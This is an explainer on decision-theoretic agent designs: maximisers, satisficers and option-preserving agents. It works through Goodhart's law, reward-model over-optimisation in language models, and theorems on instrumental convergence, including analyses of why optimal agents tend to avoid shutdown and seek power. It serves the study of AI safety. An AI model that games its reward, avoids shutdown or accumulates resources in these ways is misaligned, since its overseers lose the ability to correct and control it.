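# Utility maximisers, satisficers and option-preserving agents: how the target of optimisation shapes AI risk

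## What do maximisers, satisficers and option-preserving agents aim at?

Utility maximisers, satisficers and option-preserving agents are designs for a system that makes decisions. A utility maximiser looks for the action that scores highest on some fixed measure. A satisficer accepts any action that scores high enough. An option-preserving agent pursues its task but avoids closing off possibilities that exist now. A related design, the option maximiser, has possibilities themselves as its goal and tries to give itself, or somebody else, as many reachable futures as it can. The ideas come largely from economics and decision theory. Researchers in AI safety took them up because a capable AI system that pursues the wrong thing, or pursues a reasonable thing too hard, could do a great deal of damage. They have proposed each design as safer than some other, and critics have argued that each could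 do harm in its own way.

### Agents, policies and utility

An agent is anything that people can usefully describe as pursuing a goal. Agency comes in degrees, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses one scale for a thermostat that pursues a temperature, a chess engine that pursues checkmate many moves ahead, and a human who chooses and revises goals over decades. Goals matter because the same abilities can serve very different ones. In Levine's example, a drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. Beliefs matter too, because a drone with a harmless goal will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

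A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each state. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise.

To reason about policies, researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For example, an AI agent might run a small factory that bends wire into paperclips. A state records how much wire is in the store, how many clips are ready and whether the machine works. The actions are to run the machine, repair it or wait. The transition probabilities give the odds of each next state, so running the machine might produce a clip 99 times in 100 and jam the machine the other time. Rewards are numbers the agent receives, such as one point per clip. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes a loop in which, at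 every step, the agent observes the state and acts, and its action changes the state and earns a reward, both partly by chance. "Markov" means that the odds depend only on the present state and action, not on how the factory reached that state.

In reinforcement learning, a family of methods for solving such problems, the usual aim is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ as

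V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the last step, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. This is what the designers ask for. Levine cautions that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, so the formula defines an ideal agent and does not predict what a particular trained system will want.

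A utility function is more general. It gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and an outcome can be a whole history of the factory. When the agent is unsure which outcome will follow, it can use expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) gives an example in which a problem-solver can take a guaranteed solution of 55 moves or flip a coin for a solution of either 10 moves or 90. The coin flip averages 50 moves, so someone who cares only about average length should gamble. Suppose instead that 10 moves has a utility of 1, 90 moves a utility of 0, and 55 moves a utility of 0.6. The gamble then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the maximiser takes the guaranteed solution. If the utility of 55 moves were 0.1, it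 would gamble.

The odds are the same in both cases, and only the utility function differs. An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility, but we can't infer from this whether it is cautious or reckless, or what its goals are.

### Satisficing as Herbert Simon meant it

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon found no evidence that anyone performs such calculations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a simpler model. One of his examples is a man selling a house, who may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He sets an acceptable price of $15,000 and sells to the first buyer who beats it. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he may never have both offers to choose between.

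The other main example is chess. Sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon tried the procedure on two positions, looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position and stopping when he found one. This cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each. The player needs only a good move and doesn't have to prove that it is the best.

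Simon first called the rule "satisficing" in a 1956 paper. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce it to three steps: set an aspiration level, search until something meets it, and adjust the level if nothing does within a fixed period. They report that almost all the dealers in one study of the online used-car market priced their cars this way, starting high and cutting the price at fixed intervals until the car sold.

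Satisficing as Simon described it puts no upper limit on what an agent seeks, which weakens its appeal as a safety measure. Simon's seller would welcome a higher price, and stops only because he cannot work out whether further search would be worthwhile. Simon wrote in 1957 of people who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) also described aspirations as rising where good alternatives are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. A more capable agent would find good alternatives more easily, so it would presumably set a higher threshold.

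An agent that uses a threshold can still be maximising. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out what the seller should do if he knew the odds of every future offer. The lowest price the seller should accept today equals the price he can expect if he waits and sets his later thresholds optimally. If tomorrow is the last day and will bring an offer of $14,000 or $18,000 with equal chance, he should refuse anything under $16,000 today. He looks like a satisficer to an onlooker, but his threshold maximises the expected sale price.

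In AI safety, the meaning of "satisficer" has shifted. The online forum LessWrong defines it as an agent that aims to reach a set level of utility rather than maximise utility. Reaching the threshold is now the agent's goal, even though it may have computing power to spare. The agent's behaviour depends on how this goal is formalised. For instance, Artinger and colleagues note that maximising the chance of reaching a threshold amounts to maximising a utility function that equals one at or above the threshold and zero below it.

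### One factory, four agents

Suppose the factory has ten coils of wire. The machine can bend each coil into one paperclip or one nail, and nothing can turn either back into wire. Here are four agents that might run the factory.

- The clip maximiser makes as many paperclips as possible. It bends all ten coils and then looks for more wire.
- The nine-clip agent has a threshold of nine. It bends nine coils and is content.
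- The self-directed option maximiser keeps the most futures open to itself. Each coil can end up as a clip, a nail or plain wire, so ten coils allow 66 different final stocks. After five clips 21 remain possible, after nine clips 3, and after ten clips just 1. This agent leaves the wire alone, and would be glad of more.
- The owner-directed option maximiser keeps the most futures open to the factory's owner. It counts only the stocks that she could bring about if she chose.

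A raw count of futures is crude because it gives a tenth nail the same value as a first paperclip. Formal proposals use other measures, such as empowerment, which expresses in bits how much an agent's actions can determine its future states. But the count is enough to separate the question of what an agent values from the question of how hard it pursues it, which people tend to merge when they argue about these agents.

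If the utility function is N(s), the number of futures reachable from state s, the option maximiser picks the action with the highest expected N. This makes it an expected utility maximiser in the sense defined above. It pursues a different target from the clip maximiser, but just as hard. Of the four factory agents, only the nine-clip agent is not a maximiser. If the problem with the clip maximiser is that it maximises, changing its target to options does not by itself solve the problem. Stopping at nine clips is at best an indirect remedy if the problem is instead that paperclips are the wrong target.

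Some agents limit how strongly they optimise without using a simple threshold. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops agents that keep an expected total within a chosen range, and contrasts them with quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of a trusted distribution of actions. The grid below groups such designs as "limited" and classifies agents by what they pursue and how strongly they pursue it.

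| Target | Maximised | Satisficed | Limited | Used only as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product: paperclips | Makes as many as it can | Stops at nine | Picks at random among the more productive of the plans a human manager might follow | Makes nails, but keeps nine clips in stock |
| A resource: money | Earns as much as it can | Earns enough for the month's bills | Keeps expected earnings within a set range | Makes clips, but never overdraws the account |
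| The agent's own options | Keeps the most futures open to itself | Accepts any plan that leaves it 21 futures | Picks at random among ordinary plans that leave it many futures | Makes clips, but never drops below 21 futures for itself |
| The owner's options | Keeps the most futures open to her | Accepts any plan that leaves her 21 futures | Picks at random among ordinary plans that leave her many futures | Makes clips, but never drops below 21 futures for her |

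Two of the table's columns overlap, because a satisficed target and a constraint can be written as the same inequality. Simon illustrated this with linear programming, a method for planning under limits on things like labour and steel. Instead of looking for the plan with the highest pay-off, the planner can add a minimum pay-off to the other limits and accept any plan that meets them all. The two columns differ in whether the agent still has something else to pursue once it has met the limit.

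One agent can also belong in several cells. Engineers who build a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, may maximise its accuracy while requiring only that its false positive rate and running time stay within set limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this mixture as common where nobody has a sound way to combine the measures into one number. Calling a system "a satisficer" is therefore incomplete without saying what it satisfices and whether it maximises anything else.

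### Options as a means, an end and a constraint

An agent can keep options open without valuing them for their own sake. Suppose the factory agent earns a point for each item it supplies towards an order that arrives tomorrow, which is equally likely to be for ten clips or ten nails. Bending all the wire into clips today earns five points on average, while waiting earns ten. So the agent waits, then bends every coil once the order comes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the general rule that an expected utility maximiser compares positions by the best prospect each leaves available. Adding an option without changing the others therefore never makes a position worse for such an agent, and an option it would never take adds no value.

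People often keep options open as a means to other ends. In Simon's account of the employment contract, an employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters he will want her to type, and she does not much mind which she types, so the contract lets him postpone the choice until he knows. Simon compared this to holding wealth in cash when the future is uncertain. The choices that the contract keeps open are the employer's, because the secretary has agreed to let him decide, within limits.

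An option maximiser values options for their own sake. When the order for ten clips arrives, it has a reason to bend the wire only if filling the order would open up more futures than keeping the wire. Levine makes a similar distinction about information. An expected utility maximiser values information only because it leads to better choices. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes agents that value information directly, with a term in each policy's score for what the agent expects to learn. Levine regards that term as a less computationally demanding substitute for long-range planning, and a designer might defend a direct preference for options on similar grounds.

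When preserving options is a side constraint, it rules out some plans but is neither part of the goal nor a means to it. An agent that makes as many clips as it can from the ten coils, but may not let the number of futures fall below 21, bends five coils and stops. Unlike the option maximiser, it gains nothing from raising the number above 21. The choice of limit matters, because a bar on losing any future would forbid even the first clip, which cuts the number of futures from 66 to 55. Some option-preserving designs use a penalty instead of a bar, which can lead to quite different behaviour. If each clip earns one point and each lost future subtracts a tenth of a point, bending all ten coils earns 10 points and loses 6.5, so the agent uses up every coil. If each lost future subtracts a fifth of a point, the agent makes no clips.

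In each of these cases, it matters whose options the agent counts. Suppose the self-directed option maximiser changes the lock on the wire store. It still has its 66 futures, but the owner, who can no longer reach the wire or give the machine orders, has only the one the agent picks. The owner-directed version would give her the key, but it doesn't count the options of bystanders, people affected by an assistant that serves someone else. If it buys all the wire in the district so that she has more to choose from, it leaves less for her neighbour in the workshop next door.

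## Why can maximising a fixed goal cause harm?

The owner of the paperclip factory wants other things besides paperclips, perhaps rested staff, clean air and some wire left over for nails. But clips are easy to count, so she tells the agent to maximise them. The clip count is then a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what she cares about. Maximising it can do harm even if more clips are good, because the wire, money and working hours used to make clips can't be used for anything else.

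### Ten goods and 100 units

Suppose people value ten goods and have 100 units of a resource to divide among the goods. The value of each good is the square root of the units that go into it, so the first few units add the most value. Total value is the sum of the ten roots, and it is highest when each good gets 10 units, which gives 10 × √10, or about 31.6. An agent that maximises a proxy counting only the first good puts all 100 units into that good, and total value drops to √100 = 10.

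The proxy isn't perverse. People do value the first good, and if it starts out scarce, pursuing it helps. If the first good has x units and the other nine share the rest equally, total value is √x + 3√(100 − x), which gives these figures:

| Units in the first good | 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 30.8 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 10.0 |

The proxy improves at every step, while total value rises a little and then falls. Most of the damage comes late. Going from 10 units to 50 lowers total value by 3.3 points, but the last ten units lower it by 9.0. An agent that pursued the same bad target less hard would do much less harm.

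The harm from omitting a good also depends on whether the goods can replace one another. If total value is the sum of the roots of the ten amounts, maximising a proxy that counts only nine goods still yields a total value of 30.0. But if people need all ten, as they need both food and air, the product of the amounts is a better model of total value. Leaving one good out of the proxy then reduces total value to zero.

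### When an omission becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value, and a person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with every attribute. (In the ten-goods example, C is the number of units in use minus 100.) The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or raises it forever if it has no maximum.

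Their first theorem is that if the proxy rises with each attribute it counts, and the world settles into some final state, then every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this creates to raise one that the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four scores. Attention is scarce, so the squares of the scores can total at most 100. The best ranking scores 5 on each attribute, for a utility of 20. A ranking that maximises a proxy made up of only revenue and engagement quality scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a utility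 of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that whichever two attributes they included in the proxy, utility eventually fell below its starting level.

A floor may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a worse outcome. In that outcome, for any utility level, however low, any proxy of this kind and any attribute it omits, optimisation eventually pushes utility down to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough. This is guaranteed if and only if, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad, which tends to be true where returns diminish.

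The ten goods can't fall below zero, so they illustrate only the first theorem. But suppose that one of them is the cleanliness of a river, which can go negative. Each unit below zero subtracts a point of value and frees a unit for the good that the proxy counts. If cleanliness can fall to −300, the agent ends up with 400 units of the counted good, worth 20 points, for a total value of −280. If cleanliness could fall further, the total would be lower still.

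### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider limiting the robot's impact as one remedy. If the robot has to leave every attribute omitted from the proxy exactly as it was, the person can choose a proxy whose gains are all real. This is difficult because it requires protecting many things that nobody listed.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain before she can react. If the robot doesn't waste resources, she can ensure that its early changes help by choosing the attributes with the highest "sensitivity" for the proxy. Sensitivity is the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra use of the shared resource. She then has to update the proxy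 before the robot goes too far. This only works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts, and doesn't interfere with her ability to change its goal.

Combining the remedies works best in theory. The proxy counts only the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. If one of the ten goods has 1 unit and another has 19, the agent evens them out, and their joint value rises from 5.4 to 6.3. Repeating this with new pairs leads to the best possible allocation, but only if the assumptions behind both remedies hold.

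### Goodhart's law

Failures of this kind are known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks out lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
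- **Extremal:** very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. The link between altitude and wind speed, for instance, changes above a certain height.
- **Causal:** intervening on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anybody anything.
- **Adversarial:** other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

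Regressional error can make results worse than expected without making them harmful. If the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a proxy score 4 points above average predicts a true value only 2 points above average. But a higher score still predicts a higher true value, so more optimisation still helps. True value falls only if something else goes wrong, such as one of the other three mechanisms or a different kind of noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends critically on how likely very large errors are.

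### Over-optimising a reward model

Language models made it possible to measure the effect. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model to score highly on it. The score is a proxy for people's judgement.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as this optimisation goes further. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the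 language model itself.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The gold score R followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A penalty on moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

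They attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers tend to be better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Their set-up can't detect labels that misrepresent what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

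Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that have no separate reward model, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. But the true score doesn't have to rise and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list three other possibilities, in which it rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises.

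More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the best achievable gain in the true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, since a larger budget risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and the formula fitted closely, although for their smallest proxy model they couldn't distinguish √log M from plain log M.

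Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of repeatedly updating the proxy. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, retrained the reward model and optimised again. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. But for most methods, the gains slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. This is decent evidence that updating the proxy partly remedies over-optimisation, but the language model had only 410 million parameters, and another gold model judged its answers in place of people.

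### How much would a safe proxy have to specify?

An agent that acts in the world for months can bring about far more kinds of outcome than a model that answers one question. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy objective over outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. One is an untrained robot, which falls over and does little harm. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

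Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold. This is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs on its list to expect that it can reach one of them. They suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

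The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about a nearly identical one, which isn't true of people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that the list stays just as long if similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That seems plausible for narrow groups. But if a group were as broad as "the electricity grid keeps running", and its members were about equally good, a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them, and the list might need only a few entries. How long the list must be therefore depends heavily on how well a learned proxy generalises, which the theorem doesn't settle.

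They also proved a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy that, when optimised with some limited strength, gives a better outcome than an agent with no information. The proof doesn't give the designer a way to find that strength in practice.

### When the argument fails

As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a proxy that correlates with the goal may be unsafe to maximise, but this doesn't mean that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. A proxy can assign the wrong values to outcomes and still rank them correctly. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy that is always off by the same constant leads to the same choices as the true measure. An incomplete proxy is also fairly harmless if pursuing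 it takes little from anything else, as when a chess program on somebody's phone maximises its chance of winning. Levine cautioned that a system may not adopt its training reward as its own goal, and the theorems don't directly describe such a system.

The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the proxy always increases with more of any attribute it counts. "Make as much money as possible" fits this assumption, but "earn enough for this month's bills" doesn't, because an agent that has earned enough gains nothing by taking more. In the ten-goods example, an agent that needs 20 units of the first good can take ten units in total, spread evenly across the other nine goods, and leave total value at 31.3.

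However, it might not do so, because its target doesn't cover the other nine goods and it would be just as content with all 100 units in the first. A demanding target is harmful either way. For example, a threshold of 95 units would limit total value to 16.5. An agent that can never be certain it has reached its target may also keep working to make sure.

Money has another drawback as a target. It is useful for so many purposes that agents with very different goals have reason to want it, and a designer can easily reward it as though it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small mistake of this kind can dominate an agent's behaviour. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward of M but commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each step spent in the state that is a means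 to the goal, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there and never pursuing the goal. Similarly, an agent that gets a small reward for holding money might never spend it on what its owner wanted.

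## Do most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals, meaning things wanted for their own sake, give an agent reason to pursue the same means. For example, an agent that wants paperclips, nails or clean rivers can usually get more of them if it has money, if nobody switches it off and if it still has choices left to make. If the thesis is true, people can predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing what it wants.

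Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. He wrote that certain means would make an agent's goal easier to achieve "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list resembles Omohundro's but adds better technology, and later writers added power. Bostrom also held that an intelligent agent could want almost anything, so people can't assume that a clever machine will share their goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that his reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In formal work on the thesis, a means promotes a goal if it raises the agent's expected reward or utility.

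Bostrom's sentence contains two claims, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls goal realisation and goal pursuit. The first is that certain things would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the drawbacks of pursuing something may outweigh its usefulness. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, says a billion dollars might help him, but he is unlikely to try to make it, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

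One reply is that getting money or power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems right for downsides like tedium or guilt, but it is less convincing for time, materials and the chance of failure, which a more capable agent can reduce whatever its desires are.

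### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a Markov decision process. Pick a state s, draw a reward function R at random, and find the highest total reward that the agent could get from s. Later rewards count for less, shrinking by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) at each step. If V*_R(s, γ) is this highest total, then

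POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_R[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where E_R is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a total into something like a reward per step, so that the measure stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave a state with reward r has a total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by the factor gives r again, which is ½ on average, so the state has a POWER of ½. If the agent can instead move to any one of k states and stay there, it picks the best. The best of k draws falls below x with probability xᵏ, so its average is

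1 − ∫₀¹ xᵏ dx = k/(k + 1)

This equals 2/3 for two options and 3/4 for three. The same formula applies to the paperclip factory if each final stock counts as a state and the agent is so patient that the time spent bending wire doesn't matter:

| Clips made so far | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures still open | 66 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

Making the first five clips removes 45 futures and lowers POWER by only 0.03, while making the tenth removes two and lowers it by 0.25. Doubling the wire to 20 coils would make 231 futures available but raise POWER by only about 0.01. On these assumptions, an agent has a strong reason not to run out of choices but little reason to keep gaining more.

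Suppose instead that good outcomes are rare, so that each final stock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The best stock the agent can reach is then worth about 0.06 on average with ten coils and 0.21 with twenty, so doubling the wire more than triples the expected value. How much an agent gains from extra options therefore depends on how rare good outcomes are by its standards.

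### Counting goals

POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be switched off, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that holds whichever reward function one starts from. They define the orbit of a reward function as the set of all reward functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states. A claim about "most" goals is then a claim about most of the reward functions in each orbit.

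Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified version of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Suppose that the game can end in only three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. The agent's utilities for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possibilities:

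| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is optimal in four of the six permutations. Going left leads only to death and going right leads to two other outcomes, so the highest number is on the right twice as often, whether or not death is unpleasant. With one way to die and n other endings, survival is optimal in n out of every n + 1 permutations, provided that no two endings have the same value. The real game has thousands of other endings, so survival is optimal in almost all permutations.

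The general proof also works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the right-hand path has a copy of everything on the left, made of different states in the same arrangement, plus something extra. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many members of the orbit favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues proved this for every value of γ, provided the agent can reach the states in question only by choosing at the fork. They also proved that going right tends to lead to more POWER.

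That condition is hard to meet, but the result requires less symmetry for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends not to settle in a given state if it could settle in several others. Shutdown is often modelled as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The result concerns only where the agent ends up. A robot may cross the middle of a room on its way to somewhere else, even if few reward functions make it optimal to stay there.

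In these theorems, "most" means only that at least as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli showed that if n different swaps each redirect the agent to the larger set, and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many permutations favour the larger set. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, and four permutations favour the larger set while two favour the smaller.

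### When the count misleads

Turner and colleagues state that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their theorems describe an agent that follows an optimal policy in a world with finitely many states and always knows which state it is in. Real agents rarely satisfy these conditions. Turner and Tadepalli found the same tendency to seek power in other retargetable decision procedures, meaning those whose choices people can redirect by swapping the values of outcomes, so optimality isn't essential. Whether trained systems pursue their rewards at all is a separate question.

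The definition of POWER does not guarantee that an optimal agent seeks it. In a small example from the appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper, one path leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. POWER is an average over goals, so a path can have higher POWER if it is much better for a few goals and slightly worse for the rest.

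More seriously, the count predicts behaviour only if all the permutations are about equally likely to be the agent's goal. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. An AI system that learns about human values from reasonably good examples could be similarly unlikely to end up with the swapped values.

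Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem doesn't establish this by itself, though other work gives it some support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a proxy can push every attribute it omits to its lowest value, so a goal doesn't have to be random to be dangerous. The orbit count is best understood as a baseline for a designer who has no influence over the agent's goal. How far training moves an agent away from that baseline is an empirical question.

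The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Similarly, if Pac-Man had four "game over" screens in different colours, two of the six possible endings would involve survival, so survival would be optimal in only a third of the permutations.

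Thorstad concludes that defenders face a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to retire them. If, as is far more plausible, agents would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, we can't predict much about what they will do from the number of states on each side.

However, defenders can argue for survival without counting states. An agent still running can do nothing, which has roughly the same consequences as being switched off, or it can do something else. It therefore has every option that shutdown would leave it, plus others, however anyone labels them.

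### Which means do random goals favour?

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* develops this kind of comparison. It describes each position by the lotteries available from it, which are sets of probabilities for the final outcomes. Tarsney considers an expected utility maximiser with random goals, where any non-trivial goal is possible and swapping the outcomes in a goal doesn't change its probability. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, this agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

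Survival meets the first condition if doing nothing has the same consequences as being dead. Free information also meets it, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. Money, energy and computing power may meet the second condition if they help with everything, though Tarsney says that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. Real cases rarely meet either condition exactly, because most choices close some possibilities and open others, and even an idle robot takes up space and uses electricity.

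Gallow is less convinced that most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires about possible worlds, where a world includes everything Sia does and everything that follows. The strength of her desire for each world has the same expected value, is equally likely to fall above or below that value, and is independent of her desires for other worlds. It follows that, for any two plans, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

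This doesn't make every choice equally likely when there are more than two, and Gallow finds three biases. One favours plans that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over several worlds, so it is less likely to be very high or very low, and a plan usually needs a very high value to beat all the others. For example, Sia might choose between one certain outcome and two coin flips, each between two other outcomes. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she takes the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each coin flip about 32 per cent.

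Another bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If Sia can take a prize today or wait for any of four later prizes, and each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a four in five chance that she waits.

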